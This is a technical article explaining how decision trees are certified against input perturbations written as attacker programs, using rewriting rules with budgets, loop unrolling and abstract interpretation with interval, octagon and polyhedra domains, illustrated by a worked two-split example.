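# Certifying decision trees against input perturbations written as programs, using abstract interpretation

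## Decision trees, evasion attacks and abstract interpretation

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, each about a single feature. Someone who wants a different prediction can alter the input. For example, a loan applicant might get the loan by misstating one entry on a form, which changes the answer to one of the questions. Certifying a tree on an input means proving that no alteration in a given set changes the prediction. The method described here defines this set with a short computer program and automatically analyzes the program and the tree together, covering all of the program's possible runs at once.

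Stefano Calzavara, Pietro Ferrara and Claudio Lucchese, of Ca' Foscari University of Venice, introduced the method and a tool named TreeCert in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020), a paper for the security conference ESORICS. In *Certifying Machine Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2022), they extended the method to logistic regression and to neural networks with one hidden layer, made the analysis more precise, and released a new tool, ML-Cert. This longer article appeared in the *Journal of Computer Security* in 2023.

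### Decision trees

An instance is an input to the tree, a vector x = (x1, ..., xd) of d numerical features. A binary decision tree t is either a leaf, which holds a label of +1 or −1, or an internal node, which holds the index f of a feature, a threshold v and two smaller trees. At each internal node, the instance goes left if xf ≤ v and right otherwise, until it reaches a leaf, whose label is the prediction t(x).

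The running example has two splits:

```
if x2 <= 10:
    if x1 <= 5:  predict +1
    else:        predict -1
else:            predict +1
```

The instance (6, 8) first goes left because its second feature, 8, is at most 10. It then goes right because its first feature, 6, exceeds 5, and receives the label −1. In the plane of x1 and x2, each leaf corresponds to a rectangle, possibly unbounded, with sides parallel to the axes. The tree assigns −1 where x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 10, and +1 everywhere else. Perturbing an instance can therefore change its label only if it moves the instance across the line x1 = 5 or the line x2 = 10.

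Decision trees, usually in large groups that vote, are among the strongest models for non-perceptual data, meaning tables such as loan files and census records rather than images or sound.

### Evasion attacks and the loss under attack

An evasion attack changes an instance at prediction time to make the prediction wrong, without changing the model. A poisoning attack instead tampers with training, for instance by inserting bad examples into the training data. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) traces evasion back to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; originally 2013) showed how to find such attacks systematically by following a classifier's gradient. A decision tree has no useful gradient, since its prediction is constant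 inside each rectangle and jumps at the edges, but that gives little protection because attackers in practice often do without gradients. NIST reports a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

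To measure the damage one needs a description of what the attacker can do. Write A(x) for the set of instances that the attacker can reach from x. This set always contains x itself, because the attacker may do nothing. For a test set D of labelled instances, let A(D) be the collection of all test sets that result from replacing each pair (x, y) in D with some pair (z, y), where z is in A(x). The label y stays the same, on the assumption that the alteration leaves the truth alone: an applicant who lies about being married is the same credit risk as before. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, which presents a method for training robust trees, define the loss under attack as

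LA(t, D) = max { L(t, D′) : D′ in A(D) },

where L is an ordinary loss. When L is the error rate, the maximum is easier to handle than it looks. The attacker treats each instance independently, so LA is simply the fraction of test instances for which at least one z in A(x) gets a wrong prediction.

Suppose that the attacker can only lower x1, by at most 1, and that the test set holds three instances: (6, 8) and (8, 8) with true label −1, and (5, 11) with true label +1. The example tree classifies all three correctly, so its ordinary error rate is 0. Under attack, (6, 8) can become (5, 8), which the tree labels +1. The attacker can move (8, 8) only as far as (7, 8), which the tree still labels −1. The label of (5, 11) cannot change either, because the tree's output does not depend on x1 when x2 > 10. The attacker can therefore cause an error on one of the three instances, so the loss under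 attack is 1/3.

A reader can do this by hand for three instances and one adjustable feature, but the direct approach quickly becomes impractical for larger problems. If the attacker can flip m binary features, each instance has 2^m variants, and a test set of |D| instances requires 2^m · |D| predictions. With 20 such features and 1,000 instances, that is about a billion predictions, and every further feature doubles the number. With continuous features, A(x) is infinite, but a tree compares each feature with finitely many thresholds, so only finitely many cases differ. *TREANT* (Calzavara et al.) uses this fact to generate attacks exhaustively, and reports that doing so was computationally demanding but feasible for its experiments. The number of cases still multiplies across features. Three thresholds on each of 20 features divide the space into 4^20 cells, roughly a trillion.

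### Changes that form no distance ball

A tree may divide the space into many cells, but it has comparatively few leaves. An instance is safe exactly when A(x) contains no point from a leaf with the wrong label, so one can also verify safety by checking whether the attacker can reach any such leaf. The difficulty of this check depends almost entirely on the shape of A(x).

Most work on evasion takes A(x) to be a ball, the set of all instances within some distance ε of x. The distance is often the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single feature. This case is easy for a single tree. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives an algorithm that traverses the tree once, tracks the box that belongs to each node, and records how far x would have to move to enter it. On the example tree and the instance (6, 8), the leaf for x1 ≤ 5 and x2 ≤ 10 lies at distance 1 and the leaf for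 x2 > 10 at distance 2, so no change of less than 1 per feature can flip the prediction. The running time is proportional to the number of nodes n. For an arbitrary Lp norm, a family that includes Euclidean distance, *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) gives a running time of O(nd), where d is the number of features. Urban and Miné (2021) recount in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that verification researchers at first left decision trees aside as too easy to be interesting.

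But a ball is often the wrong set of perturbations. A small distance between two images is a fair sign that a person would not notice the difference. Distance means much less for loan applications, because a unit of age is not comparable to a unit of income, and neither is a good measure of what an applicant could misreport without being caught. In *TREANT*, Calzavara and colleagues note that perturbations may be asymmetric (an attacker may be able to lower a value but not raise it), that attackers cannot change some features, and that some attributes, such as marital status, are categorical. They replaced the ball with a list of rewriting rules. Each rule lets the attacker shift one feature and uses up part of a fixed budget.

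Some of these complaints are easy to address. If the attacker can lower x1 by up to 1 and raise x2 by up to 3, then A(x) is a lopsided box, and checking whether two boxes overlap is trivial. The budget is harder to handle because whatever the attacker uses on one feature is no longer available for another, which links the features. Conditions add further difficulty, since a rule may apply only while a feature lies in a certain range, and an earlier change may have moved the feature into or out of that range. A(x) then has no convenient formula, but a program can still generate its members.

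The open question was whether one could certify a tree against such changes without trying them all. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* answers it by treating certification as a problem about software. It models the attacker as a program that makes arbitrary choices and the tree as nested if-statements, then combines them into a single program that runs the attacker first and the tree second. The instance is safe if no run of this program ends at a wrong label. Computer scientists have been proving such properties of ordinary programs for half a century.

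### Abstract interpretation

The certification method uses abstract interpretation, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the late 1970s. Astrée, an industrial analyser based on this technique, checks aircraft control software for run-time errors. Urban and Miné report that it can handle programs of a few million lines and raises very few false alarms.

The idea is to execute a program on descriptions of sets of values, where a normal run would use the values themselves. The descriptions come from a fixed family, the abstract domain. Two functions connect the domain with actual numbers. The abstraction function α takes a set of numbers V to its description, and the concretisation function γ takes a description back to the set of all numbers that fit it. They must satisfy

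V ⊆ γ(α(V)),

so a description may cover too much but never too little. This is what over-approximation means.

The sign domain is about the smallest example. It has five descriptions: + for positive numbers, − for negative numbers, 0 for zero alone, ⊥ for the empty set, and ⊤ for "any number at all". Thus α({2, 7}) = +, and γ(+) is the set of all positive reals, which contains 2 and 7 and a great deal besides. Each operation of the program needs a counterpart on descriptions. For addition, written ⊕, one has + ⊕ + = +, since two positive numbers have a positive sum, but + ⊕ − = ⊤, since the sum of a positive and a negative number may have any sign. The general requirement is that for all sets V1 and V2

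{v1 + v2 : v1 in V1, v2 in V2} ⊆ γ(α(V1) ⊕ α(V2)).

If every operation meets this requirement, the over-approximation survives from the first line of the program to the last.

The instance (8, 8) is safe from the attacker who may lower x1 by up to 1, but an analysis in the sign domain cannot prove it. The starting value 8 becomes +. The change lies in [−1, 0], which includes zero and negative numbers, so it becomes ⊤, and + ⊕ ⊤ = ⊤. This means that x1 could have any value after the attack, so the test x1 ≤ 5 could go either way and the analysis reaches a leaf with the label +1.

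The interval domain describes a set by its lower and upper bounds, and adds intervals by adding their corresponding bounds: [a, b] ⊕ [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]. Here [8, 8] ⊕ [−1, 0] = [7, 8]. No number in [7, 8] is at most 5, so the branch to +1 is unreachable and the prediction −1 is certain. This check covers infinitely many attacks with one addition and one comparison. For the instance (6, 8), adding the same interval [−1, 0] gives [5, 6], which contains 5. Since 5 passes the test, the analysis correctly treats +1 as reachable.

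### Intervals, octagons and polyhedra

Abstract domains for numbers differ in the constraints they can express. Intervals bound each variable separately and so lose every relation between variables. Polyhedra, which Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs introduced in 1978, allow any linear inequality over any number of variables. In *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, Miné designed octagons as a compromise between the two. Octagons allow bounds on single variables and on the sum or difference of two variables, and are so named because in the plane they have at most eight edges.

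The difference appears when a budget links two quantities. Let u and w be non-negative numbers with 5u + 4w ≤ 10, where each unit of u uses 5 of an attacker's budget of 10 and each unit of w uses 4. The pairs (u, w) that satisfy these constraints form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2.5). The table gives the tightest description of the triangle in each domain, with the complexity that Miné lists for n variables.

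| Domain | Form of constraint | Tightest description of the triangle | Area | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | c1 ≤ v ≤ c2 | 0 ≤ u ≤ 2, 0 ≤ w ≤ 2.5 | 5 | linear time and memory |
| Octagons | ±v ± v′ ≤ c | the same bounds, and u + w ≤ 2.5 | 3 | cubic time, quadratic memory |
| Polyhedra | a1v1 + ... + anvn ≤ c | u ≥ 0, w ≥ 0, 5u + 4w ≤ 10 | 2.5 | exponential memory in practice |

The interval description includes the point (2, 2.5), which would require a budget of 20, twice the actual budget. The octagon excludes that point but still includes (2, 0.5), which would require 12. The polyhedron is exact, which is the reason to accept the extra computation it needs. The amount of computation depends on the number of variables, which is a concern for data with many features.

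Intervals, octagons and polyhedra can describe only convex sets, which contain every point on the line segment between any two of their points. If a variable is either −1 or 1, all three domains give it the range [−1, 1] and lose the information that it is never 0.

### Soundness and completeness

An analysis is sound if it certifies only instances whose prediction no allowed perturbation can change, and complete if it certifies all such instances. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an analysis that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

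Over-approximation makes the analysis sound. If the analysis computes a set R that contains all of A(x), and every point of R gets the correct label, then every point of A(x) does too. The converse can fail, because a point of R with the wrong label may belong to A(x), in which case there is a real attack, or it may be one of the extra points that the over-approximation includes. A robust instance that goes uncertified because of these extra points is a false alarm, which Calzavara and colleagues call a false positive in their journal article. The instance (8, 8) is a false alarm in the sign domain but is certified in the interval domain. Both analyses are sound, so the choice of domain affects only how many robust instances go uncertified.

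A method that accepts arbitrary programs cannot avoid some incompleteness. By Rice's theorem, no automatic tool can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Urban and Miné conclude that a tool must give up full automation, generality or completeness, and that abstract interpretation gives up completeness. They add that soundness may in practice hold only for an idealised version of the program, for example one that computes with exact real numbers where the actual machine rounds.

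## Writing the allowed changes as a program

A certificate covers only the input changes included in the description of the attacker, so that description has to be exact. The analysis accepts any program in an ordinary imperative language as the description, but users need not write the code by hand. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* gives a mechanical translation from a list of rewriting rules and a budget into such a program.

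### Rewriting rules and the budget

A rewriting rule has the form

[a, b] →(f, k) [δl, δu].

The rule applies to an instance x only if the feature xf lies in the interval [a, b], called the precondition. The attacker then picks any number v in the interval [δl, δu], called the magnitude, and replaces xf with xf + v. Each use of the rule has cost k. The ends of both intervals may be infinite, and a rule with the precondition [−∞, +∞] applies to every instance.

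An attacker is a pair (R, K), where R is a set of rules and K is the budget for one instance. An instance z belongs to A(x) if there are rules s1, ..., sn in R and instances p0, ..., pn such that

1. p0 = x and pn = z;
2. for each i from 1 to n, the rule si can turn p(i−1) into pi;
3. the costs of s1, ..., sn add up to at most K.

The attacker may apply the rules in any order and repeat any rule. The empty sequence has cost 0 and yields x itself.

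Under this definition, applying a given rule uses the same amount of the attacker's budget each time, whatever the size of the change. If a rule allows up to four extra working hours, an applicant who adds one hour uses as much of the budget as one who adds four.

Because a precondition applies to the current value of a feature, an attacker can sometimes change the feature more by taking a smaller first step. *TREANT*, by Calzavara and colleagues, gives the example of an instance (7, 9) and a single rule of cost 1 that adds up to 3 to the second feature while that feature lies in [6, 10]. The attacker has a budget of 2 and wants to push the second feature above a threshold of 12. Adding 3 first raises it to 12, which does not exceed the threshold, and the rule no longer applies because 12 is outside [6, 10]. Adding only 1 first raises it to 10, where the rule still applies, so the attacker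 can then add 3 to reach 13.

An exhaustive search therefore has to consider smaller steps as well as the largest ones. Calzavara and colleagues take the interval that one use of a rule can reach and split it at the tree's thresholds and at the ends of the preconditions. They try the largest change within each piece and repeat the procedure from there until the budget runs out.

The same scheme works for categorical features coded as numbers. For example, if a data set codes "divorced" as 2 and "never married" as 0, a rule with precondition [2, 2] and magnitude [−2, −2] lets a divorced applicant claim never to have married. An applicant who has never married can claim to be divorced only if another rule allows it.

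### Where the rules come from

The rules were first used to train robust trees and only later to certify them. The pair (R, K) and the definition of A(x) appear in the preprint of *TREANT* that Calzavara and colleagues posted in July 2019. In November of that year, *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019) presented a related but simpler language for describing an attacker's options. (Gradient boosting builds a group of trees one after another, each of which corrects the errors of those before it.) The journal article on ML-Cert credits the threat model to the boosted-trees paper but uses the formal definition from *TREANT*.

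In the boosted-trees paper, a model uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker wants a prediction above that amount to get a loan. One rule lets anyone who works more than zero hours a week add 4 hours for 4 units of budget, with a limit of 8 units and therefore 8 hours. Other rules let people who have never worked claim to work without pay, or let anyone add up to $2,500 of capital gains in steps of $500. Against an attacker with 300 units, enough for every change on the list, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of ordinary boosted trees fell from 0.693 to 0.630, while trees that Calzavara and colleagues had trained with these attacks in mind scored 0.658.

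*TREANT* replaced the fixed step of 4 hours with an interval of possible steps and dropped the separate limit on each rule. The attacker can then repeat any rule until the common budget runs out or the rule's precondition fails. The rules can also reproduce or approximate some of the usual distance-based attackers.

Calzavara and colleagues wrote such rules for four data sets. In the wine data, where the model predicts quality, the attacker can use 20 units of the budget to raise the alcohol level by 0.5% if it is below 11%. Lowering the residual sugar by 0.25 grams per litre takes 30 units and is allowed only if the level exceeds 2. The malware data record which functions a program calls. The attacker can switch three of these features from 0 to 1, using 20 units for each, but cannot switch any from 1 to 0, because adding a useless call to a program is easy while removing a call may break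 it. With a budget of 20, 40 or 60, the attacker can make one, two or three switches.

On the wine data, these attacks made ordinary random forests and boosted trees little better than random guessing when the attacker spent half of the largest budget. But Calzavara and colleagues chose the numbers in the rules themselves, after looking at how each feature was distributed. They present the rules as plausible scenarios for testing and note that a real deployment would need its own threat model.

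### The running attacker

The example tree from the previous section assigns −1 where x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 10, and +1 everywhere else. Its attacker, which comes from the TreeCert paper, has two rules and a budget of K = 10:

- r1 = [0, 10] →(1, 5) [−1, 0]. While x1 lies between 0 and 10, the attacker can lower it by up to 1, at a cost of 5.
- r2 = [5, 10] →(2, 4) [0, 1]. While x2 lies between 5 and 10, the attacker can raise it by up to 1, at a cost of 4.

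An attacker can use r1 n1 times and r2 n2 times only if 5·n1 + 4·n2 ≤ 10. Six pairs of whole numbers satisfy this, and the table lists them with the instances each pair can produce from (6, 8).

| Uses of r1 | Uses of r2 | Cost | Reachable from (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | the point (6, 8) |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | {6} × [8, 9] |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | [5, 6] × {8} |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | {6} × [8, 10] |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | [5, 6] × [8, 9] |
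| 2 | 0 | 10 | [4, 6] × {8} |

The preconditions cause no trouble here, because x1 stays between 4 and 6 and x2 between 8 and 10. The order of the rules therefore makes no difference, and each row of the table is a box. The boxes in the last three rows contain all the others, so

A((6, 8)) = ([4, 6] × {8}) ∪ ([5, 6] × [8, 9]) ∪ ({6} × [8, 10]).

In the plane, with an asterisk at the original instance, the set looks like this:

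```
x2
10                    |
                      |
 9            +-------+
              |///////|
 8    --------+-------*
      4       5       6    x1
```

Only the square has any area. The other two boxes are flat because an attacker who has used r1 twice has no units left, and one who has used r2 twice has only 2, too few for either rule.

Each use of a rule has a fixed cost, so small changes to both features can cost as much as large ones. Calzavara and colleagues point out in their journal article that the instance (5.5, 8.5) costs 9, although it uses only half of the change that each rule allows. The attacker cannot reach (5.5, 9.2), which would take one use of r1 and two of r2, for a total cost of 13. The set of reachable instances is also not convex. It contains (4, 8) and (5, 9) but not their midpoint, (4.5, 8.5), which would take two uses of r1 and one of r2, for a total cost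 of 14.

The attacker can flip the prediction for (6, 8). Applying r1 once at full strength takes the fewest units, 5, and produces (5, 8). The tree assigns +1 to this instance and to every other instance in the set with x1 ≤ 5. Raising x2 does not flip the prediction, because two uses of r2 bring x2 to exactly 10, which still passes the test x2 ≤ 10.

For the instance (5, 11), the precondition of r2 fails at the start, and no rule can bring x2 back into range. The attacker can only lower x1, so A((5, 11)) = [3, 5] × {11}, and the label stays +1.

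Raising the budget to 20 units increases the number of pairs within budget from 6 to 16. The attacker can now use r1 four times, r2 five times, or each rule twice. The preconditions also begin to matter for (6, 8). Five uses of r2 would otherwise raise x2 from 8 to 13, but the rule stops applying once x2 exceeds 10, so x2 can reach at most 11. This takes three uses, and the resulting instance (6, 11) has the label +1.

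### The attacker and the tree as code

The translation turns the rules into a loop. In each round the program picks a rule or stops. If it picks a rule, it tests the precondition and the remaining budget, and if both tests succeed it changes the feature and subtracts the cost. For the running example, the attacker, the tree and their combination look like this:

```
attack(x1, x2):
    K = 10
    done = false
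    while not done:
        choose one of:
            rule 1:
                if 0 <= x1 <= 10 and K >= 5:
                    x1 = x1 + any value in [-1, 0]
                    K = K - 5
            rule 2:
                if 5 <= x2 <= 10 and K >= 4:
                    x2 = x2 + any value in [0, 1]
                    K = K - 4
            stop:
                done = true
    return (x1, x2)

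predict(x1, x2):
    if x2 <= 10:
        if x1 <= 5:  return +1
        else:        return -1
    else:            return +1

predict_under_attack(x1, x2):
    (z1, z2) = attack(x1, x2)
    return predict(z1, z2)
```

The words "choose" and "any value" mark the non-deterministic steps. The original code uses random-number functions for these steps, but the analysis does not use probabilities and must cover every value a choice could produce. The option to stop lets the attacker leave some of the budget unspent. Without it, the loop could never end, because an attacker with no budget left could only keep picking rules whose tests fail.

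The possible outputs of `attack` on an instance x are exactly the members of A(x). In any run that ends, the rounds in which a test failed changed nothing, so the output results from the remaining sequence of rule uses. Each of these satisfied its precondition, and the budget tests kept the total cost at or below K, so the output meets all three conditions in the definition. Conversely, for any sequence that meets the conditions, some run picks the same rules and amounts in the same order and then stops.

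The tree is already a set of nested if-statements, so a run evaluates no more tests than the tree's depth.

On (6, 8), one run of the combined program picks rule 1 with the value −1, stops, and passes (5, 8) to the tree. Since 8 ≤ 10 and 5 ≤ 5, this run returns +1. Another run stops immediately and returns −1, but the run that returns +1 is enough to make (6, 8) unsafe.

ML-Cert automates the translation by reading the rules from a file and writing the attacker and the model as Java programs, with a few changes that make the analysis easier. The Java code has a separate variable for each feature instead of an array, and it keeps a feature's original value alongside the altered one. It also has a counter for the number of times each rule is used. The counters don't affect the output, but they turn n1 and n2 from the table above into program variables, so an analyser can relate the change in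 a feature to the amount spent on it.

A program can also describe an attacker without rules or budgets. For example, if the attacker may shift each feature once by up to a fixed amount, the program needs one addition per feature and no loop.

### Removing the loop

In the paper, the tree becomes loop-free code, but the attacker is a while loop, so the combined program contains a loop. Urban and Miné, in their review, describe the combined program as loop-free. The difference matters because an analyser can work through loop-free code once, from top to bottom, but has to go through a loop repeatedly until its description of the possible states stops growing. It may have to discard information to reach that point.

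For attackers with rules and a budget, however, one can always rewrite the program without a loop, provided that every rule has a positive cost. Let k* be the cost of the cheapest rule. An attacker who uses rules n times spends at least n·k*, and cannot spend more than K, so

n ≤ ⌊K / k*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. For the running attacker this gives ⌊10 / 4⌋ = 2.

In *TREANT*, Calzavara and colleagues use the ratio K/k* to bound the work of finding an attack that carries a feature across a given threshold. The search for a cheapest attack needs to consider only the two extremes of a rule's magnitude and the two ends of each rule's precondition. This leaves at most 2 + 2|R| possible values for each of the |R| rules, or |R|·(2 + 2|R|) moves per step. With two rules and two steps, there are at most 12² = 144 sequences. The bound grows exponentially with the budget, though it is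 loose because many of these moves are impossible.

The limit of two applies to uses of rules, and the loop itself can run for longer. It can even run for ever, for example by picking rule 1 again and again after the budget has fallen below 5. Such rounds change nothing, so every member of A(x) is also the output of a run without them, and that run uses at most two rules before it stops. Two copies of the loop's body, each with an option to do nothing, therefore produce the same set of outputs:

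```
attack_unrolled(x1, x2):
    K = 10

    choose one of:                                # first copy
        rule 1:
            if 0 <= x1 <= 10 and K >= 5:
                x1 = x1 + any value in [-1, 0]
                K = K - 5
        rule 2:
            if 5 <= x2 <= 10 and K >= 4:
                x2 = x2 + any value in [0, 1]
                K = K - 4
        nothing

    choose one of:                                # second copy
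        (the same three options)

    return (x1, x2)
```

Each of the two copies has three options, so there are nine combinations. Applied to (6, 8), they produce the six pairs of counts in the table. Some pairs occur twice because the rules can be applied in either order.

Verification tools often unroll loops in this way. Diffblue's *CProver manual* explains how CBMC, a checker for C programs, replaces a loop with nested copies of its body. CBMC can also add a check, after the last copy, that the loop's condition is false. If it proves that the check always succeeds, the number of copies was large enough. The check would fail on the attacker's loop as written, however many copies were used, because idle rounds can keep the loop going past any limit. Two small changes fix this without altering the set of outputs. The loop should end when a test fails, and it should continue only while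 at least 4 units of budget remain. After two successful uses of a rule, at most 2 units are left, so the check succeeds with two copies.

The argument fails if a rule has zero cost. If r1 had zero cost, the attacker could apply it seven times starting from x1 = 6, lowering the feature to −1, where the precondition fails. From x1 = 10 the attacker could apply it eleven times, so the number of copies would depend on the instance instead of the budget. If the rule also had no precondition, the attacker could lower x1 without limit, and no finite number of copies would reproduce A(x). The definition takes costs from the set R+, so the bound holds if one reads R+ as excluding zero. A hand-written perturbation program has no such restriction, and its loops may be unbounded.

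Even where a bound exists, it can be large, because the only rule it depends on is the one with the lowest cost. In *TREANT*'s census rules, the costs run from 1 to 100 and the largest budget is 120, which gives a bound of 120 uses, although the attacker could apply the highest-cost change only once. For the wine data in the ML-Cert article, Calzavara and colleagues set the lowest cost at 2 and the largest budget at 60, for a bound of 30. The unrolled code grows in proportion to the bound, but the number of paths through it grows exponentially. With four rules and the option to do nothing, 30 copies allow 5^30 paths, or nearly 10^21. No analyser can follow that many paths one at a time, so it has to merge its descriptions of the states where the branches meet.

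## How polyhedra over-approximate the perturbation program

A merged description must cover every state that any of the merged paths can reach. The polyhedra domain merges two descriptions into the smallest convex set that contains both. Cousot and Halbwachs designed this domain to find linear relations between program variables (*Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program*, 1978). TreeCert and ML-Cert use Polka, a polyhedra library in the Apron collection of abstract domains.

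### Constraints and generators

A polyhedron has two equivalent descriptions. One is a list of constraints of the form c1v1 + ... + cnvn ≤ d. The other is a list of generators, which are points p0, ..., pm and rays r0, ..., rk. The manual by Jeannet, in *The APRON library*, defines the set they generate as all vectors

λ0p0 + ... + λmpm + μ0r0 + ... + μkrk,

where the weights λ and μ are non-negative and the λ add up to 1. If there are no rays, these are simply the weighted averages of the points. A ray is a direction in which the set continues for ever.

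For example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) has the constraints a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 2, and its three corners are its generators. Removing the third constraint leaves the upper right quadrant, whose generators are the point (0, 0) and the rays (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Some operations are easy on constraints and others on generators. A library intersects two polyhedra by putting their constraints into one list, and merges them by putting their generators into one list. To check that a polyhedron P lies inside a polyhedron Q, it tests each generator of P against each constraint of Q. Many libraries therefore use the double description method, which maintains both lists and converts between them. Becchi and Zaffanella (2020) list NewPolka, the version of Polka in Apron, among the libraries that use this method.

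### How each program step changes a polyhedron

The perturbation program consists of assignments, random choices, tests, branches that rejoin, and possibly a loop. The table shows the operation each requires. Its last column is based on APRON's library documentation, *NewPolka (‘pk.h’)*, and applies to the mode that converts between descriptions only when necessary.

| Program step | Operation on the polyhedron | Exact? | Description required |
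|---|---|---|---|
| Linear assignment | linear map | yes | either one if the step is reversible, otherwise generators |
| Random choice from a fixed interval | stretching along one axis | yes | constraints |
| Linear test | intersection | yes | constraints |
| Join | convex hull | only if the union is convex | generators |
| Widening | removal of constraints | rarely | both |

The assignment K = K − 5 moves every point of the polyhedron by the same amount. The analyser replaces the old K with K + 5 in each constraint, so K ≥ 5 becomes K ≥ 0. Assigning a constant, as in K = 10, erases the old value. The analyser then removes K by projecting the polyhedron onto the other variables, and adds the constraint K = 10. The projection of a polyhedron is again a polyhedron, so this step is exact too.

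To handle a random choice such as x1 = x1 + any value in [−1, 0], one can introduce a new variable δ with −1 ≤ δ ≤ 0, assign x1 + δ to x1, and then project δ away. Starting from x1 = 6, this gives 5 ≤ x1 ≤ 6. In the lecture slides *Relational Numerical Abstract Domains*, Miné instead allows an interval wherever an arithmetic expression may contain a constant, so that a random choice becomes an ordinary assignment.

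This works because the program adds the random value. If it instead multiplied a feature by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, the possible pairs of old and new values would form a wedge on each side of zero. A polyhedron can describe the single wedge of an always-positive feature exactly. But if the feature can have either sign, the two wedges together are not convex, so any polyhedron that contains them also contains impossible pairs.

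A linear test adds one constraint to the polyhedron, which is exact for the states that pass. The test of rule 1 in the running attacker, 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 10 and K ≥ 5, fails when x1 < 0, x1 > 10, or K < 5. The union of these three half-spaces is not convex, so the analyser loses information if it puts them into one polyhedron. Strict inequalities such as K < 5 are a smaller problem. NewPolka has an option to support them, and with the option off, the polyhedron has to include the boundary K = 5, which is still sound.

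The join is the main source of imprecision in this program. Suppose one branch leads to the point (1, 0) and another to (0, 1), where the coordinates count the uses of the two rules. The join is their convex hull, the segment between them, so it includes (0.5, 0.5), half a use of each rule, which no run can produce. The join adds no points when the union of the two sets is convex. *Exact Join Detection for Convex Polyhedra and Other Numerical Abstractions*, by Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, studies how to detect such cases.

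### The cost of many variables

Converting between constraints and generators can take exponential time, because one list can be exponentially longer than the other. A box in n dimensions has 2n constraints and 2^n corners, so with 20 variables it has 40 constraints and 1,048,576 corners. Conversely, the convex hull of the 2n points at distance 1 from the origin along the axes has 2n corners but needs 2^n constraints. In general, for a fixed n, a bounded polyhedron with m constraints in n dimensions can have on the order of m^⌊n/2⌋ corners, so the exponent grows with the number of variables.

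In *The Gauge Domain*, Venet considers the 1978 domain impractical for programs of realistic size for this reason, and attributes the problem to convex hulls in many dimensions. Apron has some protection against runaway computations. According to Jeannet, a library may abandon an operation that takes too much time or memory, as long as it still returns a correct over-approximation. It can always return "any state at all", which is correct but useless for certification.

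The attacker's budget can make the polyhedron much simpler. Consider an attacker with 20 rules, each of which can lower a different feature by up to 1. The analyser needs 20 variables for the changes and 20 for the number of times each rule is used. Each change lies between 0 and the number of uses of its rule, which gives 40 constraints, and the budget adds one more. These 41 constraints in 40 dimensions describe a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which has only 41 corners. If the attacker can instead make each of the 20 changes once, with no common budget, the result is a box with more than a million corners, but intervals describe it exactly, so polyhedra are unnecessary. The count of 41 is a best case because the rules' preconditions and the tree's splits can cut the simplex into more complicated shapes.

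### Counters and invariants

An invariant is a relation that holds at a given point of the program in every run. Write a for the number of times the running attacker has used rule 1, and b for rule 2. Let x1 and x2 be the original features and x1′ and x2′ the features after the attack. For instances that satisfy both preconditions at the start, *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* gives four invariants:

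1. x1 − a ≤ x1′ ≤ x1
2. x2 ≤ x2′ ≤ x2 + b
3. a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0
4. 5a + 4b ≤ 10

The first two invariants follow from how much each rule can change a feature. Each use of rule 1 lowers the first feature by at most 1 and never raises it, so after a uses the total decrease lies between 0 and a. The same reasoning bounds the increase in the second feature under rule 2. The fourth invariant is the budget, which prevents the attacker from using both rules fully.

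An earlier paper, *Delay analysis in synchronous programs*, applied polyhedra to programs that count delays and found the results particularly precise for counters. A counter changes by a constant at each step, so its relations to other quantities are often linear.

The program already has a variable K for the remaining budget, and K could do part of the counters' work. Each use of rule 1 lowers K by 5 and changes x1′ by at most 1, and each use of rule 2 lowers K by 4 and changes x2′ by at most 1. So the inequality

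5(x1 − x1′) + 4(x2′ − x2) + K ≤ 10

holds throughout every run. Together with K ≥ 0, it gives the same limit on the features as the four invariants. The counters, however, must be whole numbers, and an analyser can use this fact to tighten the limit.

### The loop, round by round

To find a loop invariant, the analyser starts with the state before the loop, applies the loop's body, and joins the result with what it had before. It repeats this until the join adds nothing new. The final polyhedron contains every state that any number of loop iterations can produce.

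The published descriptions of the two tools give only the final invariants for the running attacker. The rounds here are a hand calculation that treats the counters as real numbers, not a log of either tool. The remaining budget is always K = 10 − 5a − 4b, so the calculation can be done in the plane of a and b. The test K ≥ 5 for rule 1 becomes 5a + 4b ≤ 5, and the test K ≥ 4 for rule 2 becomes 5a + 4b ≤ 6. For the instance (6, 8), the preconditions exclude no state that passes these tests.

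Rule 1 moves a point one unit to the right and rule 2 moves it one unit up. The table gives the corners of the regions each rule produces. All regions also satisfy a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

| Round | Region before | Corners after rule 1 | Corners after rule 2 | Region after the join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the point (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | a + b ≤ 1 |
| 2 | a + b ≤ 1 | (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2) | a + b ≤ 2 |
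| 3 | a + b ≤ 2 | (1, 0), (2, 0), (1, 1.25) | (0, 1), (1.2, 1), (0, 2.5) | 5a + 4b ≤ 10 |
| 4 | 5a + 4b ≤ 10 | as in round 3 | as in round 3 | no change |

In the first two rounds, every point of the region passes both budget tests, so the rules shift the whole region. After round 2, the region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Its points with whole-number coordinates are exactly the six pairs that the attacker's budget allows.

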